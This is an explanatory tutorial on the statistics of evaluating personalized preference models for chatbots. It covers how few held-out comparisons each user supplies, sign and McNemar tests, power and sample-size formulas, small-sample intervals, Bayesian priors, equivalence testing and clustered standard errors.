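# Statistical power and significance testing for per-user gains from personalization when each user supplies few comparisons

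## What is a per-user gain, and how much data is there to measure it?

A preference model predicts which of two answers a person would choose. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, train preference models (often called "reward models" in the literature) on records of human choices and use the predictions to steer a chatbot toward answers that people like. They usually pool everybody's choices to train a generic model, which makes the same prediction for every user. A personalized model's prediction also depends on who the user is.

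People disagree about which answers they prefer, which is a reason to expect personalization to help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw twenty everyday prompts with four candidate answers each, and preferences differed widely within every country. To predict these preferences better, a personalized model has to learn each person's taste from their own choices, and measuring the gain requires further choices by the same person. In most datasets, each person supplies between a few and a few tens of choices, which have to be split between learning and measurement.

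### One user and twenty held-out choices

Suppose a user named Ruth types a question into a chat service, sees two answers side by side, and clicks on the one she prefers. The service stores a record, called a comparison, containing her user number, the question, both answers and her choice.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a real comparison in which a person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer. Nearly anybody would have, since the first was wrong, so a generic model can predict that choice without any information about the person. Personal taste can have more influence when Ruth picks a two-line answer over an equally correct two-page one.

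Suppose Ruth has made 60 comparisons. The evaluator trains on 40 of them and holds out the other 20, because a model may simply have memorized the choices it learned from. Each model then scores both answers in every held-out comparison, and the answer with the higher score counts as its prediction. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, tested a generic model and several personalized ones on the same held-out pairs in this way. Their generic model was a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Ruth's invented results are these:

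| | Generic model right | Generic model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized model right | 10 | 4 |
| Personalized model wrong | 2 | 4 |

The generic model predicts 12 of her 20 choices correctly (60%), and the personalized model predicts 14 (70%). Her per-user gain, *g*, is the personalized model's accuracy minus the generic model's accuracy on the same choices, which is 10 percentage points here.

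Most of the table does not matter to that number. On ten comparisons both models are right and on four both are wrong, and these 14 cancel out. The gain comes entirely from the six discordant comparisons, the ones that exactly one of the two models predicts correctly. Write *b* for the number that only the personalized model gets right, *c* for the number that only the generic model gets right, and *n* for all held-out comparisons:

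*g* = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (4 − 2) / 20 = 0.10

*d* = (*b* + *c*) / *n* = 6 / 20 = 0.30

Here *d* is the share of discordant comparisons, and the gain cannot exceed it. If a personalized model agrees with the generic one on 95 choices out of 100, its gain is at most 5 points, even if it is right on all of the other 5.

### How far chance can move the result

Ruth's 10 points are an observed gain. Her true gain is the figure she would show over an unlimited supply of comparisons like these, and twenty comparisons give only a rough idea of it. All the numbers below are calculations from her invented results, on the assumption that the 20 comparisons are independent of one another. (Comparisons from the same conversation usually are not, which makes the real uncertainty larger.)

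The standard error is the typical distance between the observed figure and the true one if the evaluator repeated the measurement many times. Each comparison adds +1, 0 or −1 to the count in the personalized model's favor, which gives a standard error of √((*d* − *g*²) / *n*), or about 12 points for Ruth, more than the gain itself. Testing both models on the same choices helps, because with two separate sets of 20 choices and the same accuracies, the standard error would have been 15 points.

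A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A common approximation is the observed figure plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This gives Ruth an interval from −14 to +34 points, but the approximation is crude because she has only six discordant comparisons.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption of no effect that the evaluator tries to rule out. Here the null hypothesis is that Ruth's true gain is zero, so each discordant comparison is equally likely to favor either model, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. Six tosses of a fair coin split four to two or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 44/64, so Ruth's p-value is 0.69. By convention, researchers call a result significant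 when the p-value is below 0.05, the 5% level, so hers is far from significant. Her data are consistent with a true gain of zero, but also with one of 25 points. The p-value does not mean that there is a 69% chance that personalization does nothing for her.

Power is the probability that a test detects a gain of a stated size when that gain is real. With six discordant comparisons, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if one model wins all six. If the personalized model's true win rate on discordant comparisons is two in three, the proportion observed for Ruth, it has about a 9% chance of winning all six, so the test would miss this real gain about 91% of the time. The minimum detectable gain of a study design is the smallest true gain that the design detects with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

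### How many comparisons a real person supplies

The Zuma example is based on the PRISM dataset, which much of the research on personalization relies on. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people, of whom 1,396 had conversations with language models, averaging 5.7 each. In the opening turn of a conversation, up to four models answered, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", instead of clicking on one of two answers as Ruth did. The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers per turn, which the person also rated.

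Researchers therefore have to turn ratings into pairs, and the rule they choose decides how much data a person seems to have. PRISM contains 27,172 rated turns, or 19.5 per person by calculation. *EXACT* (2026) gives the same 19.5 as the average number of comparisons, which amounts to one pair per turn. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) sets the highest-rated answer in a turn against the lowest-rated one. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, took every possible pair instead, so that four answers make six pairs and two answers make one. Under that rule PRISM could yield at most 67,227 pairs by calculation, or about 48 per person. (Their own tally starts from 68,371 pairs, which is more than the design allows. Kirk's team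 gives the same number as its count of rated answers, so the label is probably a slip.)

Forty-eight pairs give much less information than 48 separate choices would. If a person rates answer A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows. Pairs from later turns are also less informative because both answers come from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that such answers resemble each other and get closer ratings, so many of these pairs are near-ties.

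Ryan and colleagues dropped near-ties, meaning pairs with ratings less than 10% apart. They then kept only users with at least five pairs, questions on which a language model judged that reasonable people might disagree, and pairs on which five language-model judges did not all agree. The resulting benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, has two subsets. One has 723 PRISM users with a median of 22 pairs. The other has 131 users with a median of 7 pairs, drawn from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The five-pair minimum alone cut the Chatbot Arena data from 13,383 users to 1,004, because most visitors had left too few choices to learn from, let alone to test on.

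Only held-out comparisons can measure a gain, and they are far fewer than these totals. PersonalRewardBench tests on the last 30% of each test user's history, which works out to about two pairs for the median Chatbot Arena user and six or seven, from one or two conversations, for the median PRISM user. *EXACT* samples ten PRISM users and holds out a fifth of each one's pairs, or about four per person and 40 in all. Bose and colleagues split each PRISM user's conversations in half, which left about 3.8 examples per person for training and roughly as many for testing. *PerSPL* (2026) requires at least 25 training comparisons per person in its Chatbot Arena data, and only 38 users qualify.

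One way to get more test pairs per person is to hold out whole people. *PEBS* (2026) does this with PRISM and tests on 5,402 pairs from 278 people the model has never seen, about 19 pairs each. This works for a generic model, which needs no data from the person, but a personalized model would have to use some of the 19 pairs to learn the person's preferences.

Two other datasets have more data per person. Zhang's team also released Community Alignment, in which 3,603 annotators made 233,319 choices, with a median of 67 choices over 26 conversations. Annotators chose one of four answers and did not rank the other three, so each choice gives three pairs rather than six. The median annotator therefore has about 200 pairs (3 × 67), but these come from only 67 decisions. The answers also differ more than usual because the researchers prompted a model to write candidates that represent diverse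 values. This should reveal more differences between users for a personalized model to learn.

Reddit TL;DR, by contrast, has many comparisons from each of a small number of people, who chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed everyone with fewer than 50 annotations, which left 40 people with about 3,750 pairs each. It limited training to 100 or 150 pairs per person to imitate scarce feedback, but tested on the full held-out half. The gain for any one of these annotators can therefore be measured with some precision, but 40 people who judged summaries are a weak basis for statements about chatbot users in general.

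*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PersonalRewardBench, has 2,830 pairs but only one question per user. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, one to satisfy a list of things the user wanted and one to violate it. No user chose between the answers, so strictly the benchmark contains no comparisons made by users, and accuracy on it measures agreement with written criteria. Simulated users have a similar limitation, because a gain for them doesn't show that real users would gain. Bose's team created 2,000 simulated users by randomly mixing the scores of ten existing reward models, and could test on 1,000 prompts.

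| Dataset and selection | People | Total per person | Held out per person (calc. = calculated from reported counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, one pair per rated turn (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,396 | 19.5 pairs (calc.) | 6 with a 30% hold-out (calc.) |
| PRISM, highest against lowest rating | 1,246 | 18 to 19 pairs (calc.) | about 9 pairs |
| PRISM in *EXACT* | 10 | about 20 pairs | 4 pairs (calc.) |
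| PRISM in PersonalRewardBench (Ryan and colleagues) | 723 | median 22 pairs | 6 or 7 pairs (calc.) |
| Chatbot Arena in PersonalRewardBench (Ryan and colleagues) | 131 | median 7 pairs | 2 pairs (calc.) |
| Chatbot Arena in *PerSPL* | 38 | at least 31 pairs (calc.) | at least 6 pairs (calc.) |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,603 | median 67 choices among four answers | 20 choices with a 30% hold-out (calc.) |
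| Reddit TL;DR (Cai and colleagues) | 40 | about 3,750 pairs | about 1,875 pairs (calc.) |
| Personalized RewardBench (Ma and colleagues) | 2,830 | 1 constructed pair | 1 constructed pair, no recorded choice |

### Four claims that need different data

If a paper reports that a personalized model beats a generic one by two points, a reader may take this to mean that the average user gains, that gains differ between users, that a particular user gains, or that every user gains. Papers often switch between these claims, though each needs quite different data to support it.

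Showing that the average user gains takes the least data. Chance errors in individual gains largely cancel over many people, so a handful of comparisons from each of several hundred people may be enough, and in principle even one each. PRISM is well suited to measuring this average, but Reddit TL;DR is not, because an average over only 40 people depends heavily on who they happen to be.

The average gain across users doesn't show how many of them are worse off. If half of all users gain 20 points and the other half lose 10, the average is still a gain of 5 points. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of which claims about human preferences the evidence can support, gives a similar example for opinion polls. Two equally large groups choose option A with probability 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities matches the overall 50–50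 split perfectly but is badly wrong about both groups.

An evaluator needs many people and at least two held-out comparisons from each to show that gains differ between users. A Chatbot Arena user with two held-out pairs can only have an observed gain of −100, −50, 0, 50 or 100 points, so observed gains would vary widely even if everyone's true gain were the same. Repeated comparisons from the same person make it possible to estimate how much of this variation is chance. With one question per user, as in Personalized RewardBench, chance variation can't be separated from real differences between users, no matter how many users there are.

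A claim about Ruth in particular needs a lot of data from Ruth. Other users' comparisons can help only if we assume she resembles them in some way, and that assumption will mislead us if she is unusual.

These datasets fall far short of showing that every user gains. That would take enough comparisons from each user to tell whether that user gains, and a single user who truly loses would refute the claim. Yet the field tends to use language that suggests it. Cai and colleagues write that true personalization demands "consistent performance for every individual", and as evidence they report accuracy averaged over all users and over the worst-served 10%, 20% and 50%. The figures for the worst-served users are more informative than an overall mean, but they are still group averages, and they measure accuracy rather than gain. The personalized model may be more accurate than the generic one for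 a user in the bottom 10%, and less accurate for a user whom it predicts correctly nine times in ten.

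## How large must one person's gain be before that person's data can show it?

With 15 held-out comparisons from one user, a test reaches 80% power only if the user's true gain is at least about 48 percentage points and the personalized model wins every discordant comparison. Detecting a gain of 5 points usually takes several hundred comparisons. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are calculations that treat a user's comparisons as independent.

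### At least six discordant comparisons

The coin-toss calculation behind Ruth's p-value works for any number of discordant comparisons. If there are *m* of them and the model that does better wins *k*, the two-sided p-value is

*p* = 2 × [C(*m*, *k*) + C(*m*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*m*, *m*)] / 2^*m*

C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *m*. If the split is even, *p* is 1. Statisticians call this a sign test or the exact McNemar test.

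A unanimous result gives the smallest possible p-value, which is 2/2^*m* for *m* discordant comparisons. Five wins out of five give 2/32, or 0.063, and six out of six give 2/64, or 0.031. A user with fewer than six discordant comparisons therefore can't reach the 5% level, however good the personalized model is. With six, seven or eight, one model has to win them all. A result can include one loss and still be significant if there are at least nine discordant comparisons, two losses if there are at least twelve, and three if there are at least fifteen.

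For a user with 15 held-out comparisons and *d* = 0.2, the models disagree on three comparisons on average, and the chance that they disagree on six or more is 6.1%. If the personalized model wins every discordant comparison, the true gain is 20 points, the largest that *d* = 0.2 allows. The test would still miss that gain 94% of the time.

Most real users have supplied even fewer comparisons. The median PRISM user in PersonalRewardBench has about seven test pairs. At *d* = 0.2, about one in 2,700 users with seven pairs would have the six discordant comparisons that the test needs. The median Chatbot Arena user can never have six, because that user has only two test pairs.

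A larger *d* allows larger gains. In the best case, where the personalized model wins every discordant comparison, the minimum detectable gain is about 73 points with 9 comparisons, 48 points with 15 and 37 points with 20. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a 48-point gain is possible only if the generic model is right at most 52% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Six discordant comparisons make significance possible, but 80% power usually takes more. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) calculated the split needed for a planned fairness test, which checks whether a chatbot refuses one of two requests that differ only in the social group they mention. For the exact test to have 80% power, the true split has to be about 91 to 9 with nine discordant pairs, or about 84 to 16 with 15. At *d* = 0.2, a user needs about 75 comparisons to supply 15 discordant ones,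 and a split of 84 to 16 then means a gain of about 14 points.

### How many comparisons a given gain requires

For larger samples, a simple formula is accurate enough. The standard error of an observed gain is √((*d* − *g*²) / *n*), and the result is significant if the observed gain is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that line 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The true gain must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

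*n* = 7.85 (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this sample-size formula to public rankings of language models; here it is rewritten in terms of *d* and *g*. The table shows how many held-out comparisons one user would have to supply.

| True gain *g* | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,955 | 3,917 | 5,880 | 7,842 |
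| 5 points | 306 | 620 | 934 | 1,248 |
| 10 points | 71 | 149 | 228 | 306 |
| 20 points | impossible | 31 | 51 | 71 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A higher *d* also raises this number, because discordant comparisons that cancel out add noise without adding to the gain. The formula underestimates the number needed for the smallest samples. Where it gives 31 comparisons, the exact test needs 39.

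In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated two models that disagree on 10% of test items, with one model 2 percentage points more accurate than the other. McNemar's test had a power of about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000, which is in line with the 1,955 in the table.

Standard software can mislead an evaluator about the required sample size. Kotawala considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose results on the same items have a correlation of 0.30, giving *d* = 0.33. The correct sample size is 1,028. Some widely used calculators, including G*Power, are built for two separate samples. An evaluator who takes the per-sample figure from one of these and multiplies it by one minus the correlation to adjust for the shared items gets 515, about half the correct size.

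Among the datasets described so far, only Reddit TL;DR has enough data per person to detect small gains. With about 1,875 held-out pairs and *d* = 0.2, the minimum detectable gain for one annotator is about 3 points. At the same *d*, detecting even the maximum gain takes at least 39 held-out choices, so 20 from a Community Alignment annotator are far too few.

Benchmarks that split their items into small groups have the same problem. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 test items per language. At the stricter 1% significance level, two systems that disagree on 25% of the items would need a 34-point gap for 80% power, so *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems within a language. Such a gap is impossible, because systems that disagree on 25% of items can't differ by more than 25 points.

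An evaluator can measure *d* for Ruth without asking her anything, by running both models on a large set of prompts and answer pairs and counting how often they predict different answers. This works because each comparison has two answers, so exactly one model is right whenever the models disagree, whichever answer Ruth would choose.

It also suggests that an evaluator collecting new data can use fewer choices by asking Ruth only about pairs on which the models disagree. At *d* = 0.2, a 5-point gain means the personalized model wins 62.5% of these discordant comparisons. Detecting this takes about 118 choices, compared with 620 if the evaluator picks pairs at random. The evaluator then multiplies the win rate minus the loss rate by *d* to get the gain over ordinary use. Still, 118 choices are more than most people in these datasets have made in total.

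The formula also requires a guess at the true gain. A guess from outside the user's own data, such as the average gain in an earlier study, is better than the gain just observed. Card and colleagues warn against using the observed gain because power calculated from it is only the p-value in another form.

### A significant result from fifteen comparisons

Suppose the user with 15 comparisons and *d* = 0.2 has a true gain of 5 points. On any one comparison, only the personalized model is right with probability 0.125, only the generic model with probability 0.075, and the two agree with probability 0.8. The number of discordant comparisons varies by chance, so power is a sum over the possibilities:

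| Discordant comparisons | Probability | Chance that the test then favors the personalized model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 93.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.3% | 6.0% | 0.26% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.05% |
| 8 or more | 0.4% | 2% to 9% for the likeliest counts | 0.01% |

The power is about 0.3%. If 1,000 users like this one each had a true gain of 5 points, the test would detect it for about three of them.

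Those three users would appear to gain far more than they actually do. The smallest significant result is six wins and no losses in 15 comparisons, an observed gain of 6/15, or 40 points. That is eight times the true gain, and the user's data would not reveal the exaggeration. If the evaluator reports only significant results, the report can't contain an accurate estimate for any user with this true gain.

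*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) named two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate ("S" for sign) is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. For the user with 15 comparisons, the exaggeration ratio is 8.3 and the Type S error rate is about 4%, so about one significant result in 25 would suggest that personalization harms someone it helps.

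Gelman and Carlin's example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. The result was significant, with a p-value of 0.015 and a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. They calculated that even if the true difference were a full point, significant results from such a study would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

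Exaggerated estimates and wrong signs both become less of a problem as power grows. For normally distributed estimates, they found that exaggeration becomes a concern when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs when it is below about 10%. The exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it was 1.9 in a simulation by Card and colleagues with 25% power. At that ratio, a 2-point improvement would look like nearly 4 points, on average, when the result was significant.

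*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (Type M, for magnitude, refers to exaggeration) argues that, instead of planning with these quantities, researchers should state the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant. It also recommends testing against a minimum effect that matters rather than against exactly zero. For the user with 15 comparisons, the critical effect size is 40 points, which is enough to show that the design is hopeless. Gelman (2016) writes in *More on my paper with John Carlin* that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarize results by their statistical significance at all.

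### Would a less strict test help?

The exact test is stricter than its 5% level suggests. If the user with 15 comparisons has no true gain, the test's false alarm rate is only 0.16%, mainly because there are rarely enough discordant comparisons to reach significance. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 0.9% across the situations they examined with 10 to 30 pairs, and they advise against ever using it.

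They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Five wins out of five then give 2/32 − 1/32, or 0.031, which is significant. One of their examples is a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed overreactive airways, and one child who had them before the transplant no longer did afterward. The exact p-value is 0.070, and the mid-p value is 0.039.

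The mid-p version doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%, but Fagerland and colleagues found that the rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 situations. The rate for McNemar's original version, which uses a normal approximation, exceeded 5% in 29% of them, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Advice still differs. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small to moderate samples. The software library that Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes uses the exact test below 25 discordant comparisons. For a single user the choice matters little, as the calculation for 15 comparisons, *d* = 0.2 and a true gain of 5 points shows:

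| Version of the test | Unanimous wins needed | Power | Smallest significant gain | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6 | 0.3% | 40 points | 4% |
| Mid-p | 5 | 1.3% | 33 points | 6% |
| Normal approximation | 4 | 4.2% | 27 points | 10% |

Even the most lenient version misses the gain about 96% of the time, and one in ten of its significant results points the wrong way. The mid-p test is a reasonable default, but only more data makes a 5-point gain detectable. (Running any of these tests on thousands of users raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

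### Intervals that work with a handful of comparisons

An interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows which gains are compatible with the data. It is easiest to start with the win rate, the share of discordant comparisons that the personalized model wins. A win rate of 50% means no gain. Ruth's personalized model won four of six discordant comparisons. Suppose that another user's won three of three. Four common methods give these 95% intervals for the true win rate:

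| Method | Ruth, 4 of 6 | Other user, 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 29% to 104% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 30% to 90% | 44% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 22% to 96% | 29% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 29% to 90% | 40% to 99% |

The normal-approximation interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. For Ruth, it extends past 100%, which is impossible. For the other user, who has three wins in three comparisons, it has zero width, which would mean that three wins are enough to prove the personalized model always wins. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times to see how much the result varies, also gives this user a zero-width interval, because every resample contains only wins.

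The Wilson method avoids this by keeping the true rates under which the observed rate would be unsurprising, using the standard error that each candidate rate implies. The exact method keeps every rate that an exact test wouldn't reject, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but makes the interval wide. The Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each win rate is before any data are seen, and updates it with the data.

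Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for calculating uncertainty intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. They set the true accuracies themselves, so they could count how often each interval contained the right value. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their intended coverage.

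Bowyer and colleagues argue against the approach Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which is to calculate standard errors from the central limit theorem and compare two models by their differences on each question. The disagreement is narrower than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests, because Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands. A single user clearly supplies too few comparisons to meet either condition.

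A gain is harder to handle than a win rate because it also depends on *d*. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions, and in small samples every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of its target coverage. But their main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which favored that method. When they changed the distribution and kept the prior, Bayesian coverage was still generally no worse than the normal approximation's.

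### What a Bayesian answer owes to its prior

A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, which is the distribution of plausible values for Ruth's gain after seeing the data. The posterior gives the probability that she gains at all, which a p-value can't provide.

To keep the calculation short, we treat *d* as known to be 0.3. The gain is then 0.3 × (2*w* − 1), where *w* is the true win rate. A convenient prior for *w* is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters behave much like counts of earlier wins and losses. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every win rate as equally likely. Adding Ruth's four wins to the first parameter and her two losses to the second gives the updated distribution, Beta(5, 3).

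The table also includes two other priors. The skeptical one, Beta(20, 20), puts most of its probability on win rates between about 35% and 65%. The optimistic one, Beta(24, 16), is centered on 60% and might reflect good results for earlier users.

| Prior | Chance of a positive gain before Ruth's data | After Ruth's data | Expected gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 77% | 7.5 points | −13 to +24 |
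| Skeptical | 50% | 62% | 1.3 points | −7 to +10 |
| Optimistic | 90% | 93% | 6.5 points | −2 to +15 |

The same six discordant comparisons give a probability of 62% or 93%, depending on the evaluator's prior. The optimist was already 90% sure, and Ruth's comparisons barely changed that. With ten times the data in the same proportions, 40 wins and 20 losses, the three probabilities would be 99.5%, 98% and 99.8%, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

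Seemingly neutral uniform priors on accuracy give too much weight to large gains. If an evaluator puts independent uniform priors on the accuracies of both models, as Bowyer and colleagues do, the prior probability that the models differ by more than 29 points is 50%. That probability is implausibly high for a personalized and a generic model that agree on most choices. With so little data to correct them, these priors also make large gains look more plausible than they are in the final estimate.

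A tighter prior is more realistic but needs a justification, because it will determine most of the result. The best basis for it is usually data from other users, as in the hierarchical methods discussed later. An evaluator who has only Ruth's data should report the result under several priors, so that readers can see how much it depends on her data.

### Why a non-significant result doesn't mean no gain

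We can't conclude from Ruth's p-value of 0.69 that personalization doesn't help her. For the user with 15 comparisons, the probability of a non-significant result is 99.8% if the true gain is zero and 99.7% if it is 5 points, so such a result provides almost no evidence about which is true.

Some evaluators now report the smallest effect their study could have detected. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how language models use stored memories, found no significant effect in a sample of 172. The smallest effect it could have detected with 80% power was three to four times the one observed. The paper concludes that an effect too small to detect explains the result at least as well as no effect does. Alseelawi and Aljumaily's protocol requires anyone who reports no evidence of an effect to also report the smallest effect the design could have detected.

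Power falls gradually below the minimum detectable gain, from 80% at that gain to 50% at about 70% of it, so a test detects gains between those two points more often than it misses them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) goes slightly too far when it describes effects below the minimum as "only more often missed than found".

To show that Ruth's gain is negligible, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, the evaluator chooses a margin, such as 5 points, within which a gain or loss would make no practical difference. The null hypothesis is now that the true gain lies outside the margin. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gain of 5 points or more and one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gain lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

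If the true gain is exactly zero, 80% power requires about

*n* = 8.56 *d* / margin²

comparisons. The constant is (1.645 + 1.28)². The first number is the cutoff for a one-sided 5% test, and the second allows each test a 10% chance of failure, because both have to succeed. At *d* = 0.2, a margin of 10 points takes about 171 comparisons, 5 points takes 685, and 3 points takes about 1,900. If the true gain is small but not zero, the numbers are higher still.

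With 15 comparisons, a 90% interval around an observed gain near zero extends about 19 points in each direction. Since *d* = 0.2 already limits the gain to 20 points in either direction, the user's choices barely narrow that range.

Pooled data can be precise enough to test such a margin even when small groups are not. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway language models' decisions, and treated differences within 3 points as practically zero. With 20 repetitions per condition, the smallest detectable effect was 44 points. Over all 14,618 decisions, it was about 2 points, and the observed effect was 0.3 points. This supports a conclusion about the average effect, but not about the effect in any single condition. Similarly, a near-zero average gain over many users wouldn't show that Ruth's own gain is near zero.

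Neither a gain nor a loss can exceed *d*. If Ruth's *d* is smaller than the margin, the evaluator can establish equivalence without collecting any of her choices, by running the two models on enough pairs of the kind she sees.

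## How should the uncertainty of an average gain be calculated?

An average gain over several hundred users can be precise even when no individual gain is. Its error bar has to account for each person having supplied several related comparisons. The standard solution treats the user, not the comparison, as the unit of sampling. Social scientists have long made such corrections, and Miller recommended them for language-model evaluations in 2024. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are calculated from invented data or stated assumptions.

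### Why related comparisons carry less information

Comparisons can be related in three ways. The closest relation is between pairs from the same rating. A rating of four answers produces six pairs, and each answer appears in three of them. If a model badly overrates the answer that Ruth liked least, that one mistake can make it get three pairs wrong.

Pairs from the same conversation share a topic, so a model that wrongly predicts what Ruth wants from job interview advice may be wrong throughout that conversation. Finally, all of Ruth's comparisons come from the same person. If the personalized model has correctly learned that she likes short answers, it gains on many of her comparisons, but it loses on many if it has learned the opposite.

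Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how closely the observations in a cluster are related. If each comparison scores +1 when the personalized model wins, −1 when it loses, and 0 when the models agree, ρ is the correlation between the scores of two comparisons from the same cluster. It is 0 if the two scores are no more alike than scores from different clusters, and 1 if they are always identical.

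With *m* comparisons in each cluster, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent comparisons by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would carry the same information.

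In PersonalRewardBench, the median PRISM user has 22 pairs and the median number of conversations is five, which gives 4.4 pairs per conversation. Assuming ρ within a conversation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3.4 × 0.3 = 2.02, and the 22 pairs carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. They would be equivalent to about 16 independent pairs if ρ were 0.1, and about 7 if it were 0.6. At a design effect of 2.02, one user needs about 1,250 comparisons instead of 620 to show a 5-point gain at *d* = 0.2.

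In practice, ρ varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for math problems generated from the same template, but only 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project. When Qiu drew 100 math problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw, compared with 9.2 points when Qiu drew ten problems from each of ten templates.

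The design effect is only a rough guide, though. On separate test data, it predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, and Qiu's draws used up a large share of a limited one. A prediction that accounted for the limited supply was also 3.5.

Qiu's values describe the accuracy of a single model. For an average gain, the evaluator has to estimate ρ from the differences between the two models, because a user whose choices are easy for both models contributes mostly differences of zero.

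Even a small ρ matters when each user supplies many comparisons. Suppose ρ within a user is 0.05, which at *d* = 0.2 means users' true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points. With seven test pairs per user, the design effect is only 1.3. With the 1,875 held-out pairs of a Reddit TL;DR annotator, it is about 95, so the 75,000 pairs from all 40 annotators provide about as much information as 800 independent pairs.

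### The clustered standard error

An evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to correct the standard error. Write *x* for the score of one comparison (+1, 0 or −1), *ḡ* for the average score over all *N* comparisons, and *u* for a user. The clustered standard error is

SE = (1/*N*) × √[ Σ over users ( Σ over *u*'s comparisons (*x* − *ḡ*) )² ]

The formula adds up each user's deviations from the average, then squares the sum. If a user's deviations mostly have the same sign, the sum is large, and if they are unrelated, they tend to cancel. The ordinary formula squares each deviation separately, so it doesn't account for whether a user's deviations are related.

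Suppose that 200 users have six held-out comparisons each, and that no user has both a win and a loss for the personalized model:

| Wins minus losses for the personalized model | Number of users |
|---|---|
| +2 | 40 |
| +1 | 56 |
| 0 | 34 |
| −1 | 40 |
| −2 | 30 |

The personalized model wins 136 of the 1,200 comparisons and loses 100, an average gain of 3 points. The ordinary standard error is 1.28 points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.5. The clustered standard error is 1.60 points, which gives an interval from −0.1 to 6.1. This interval includes zero, so the gain is not significant when the evaluator accounts for clustering.

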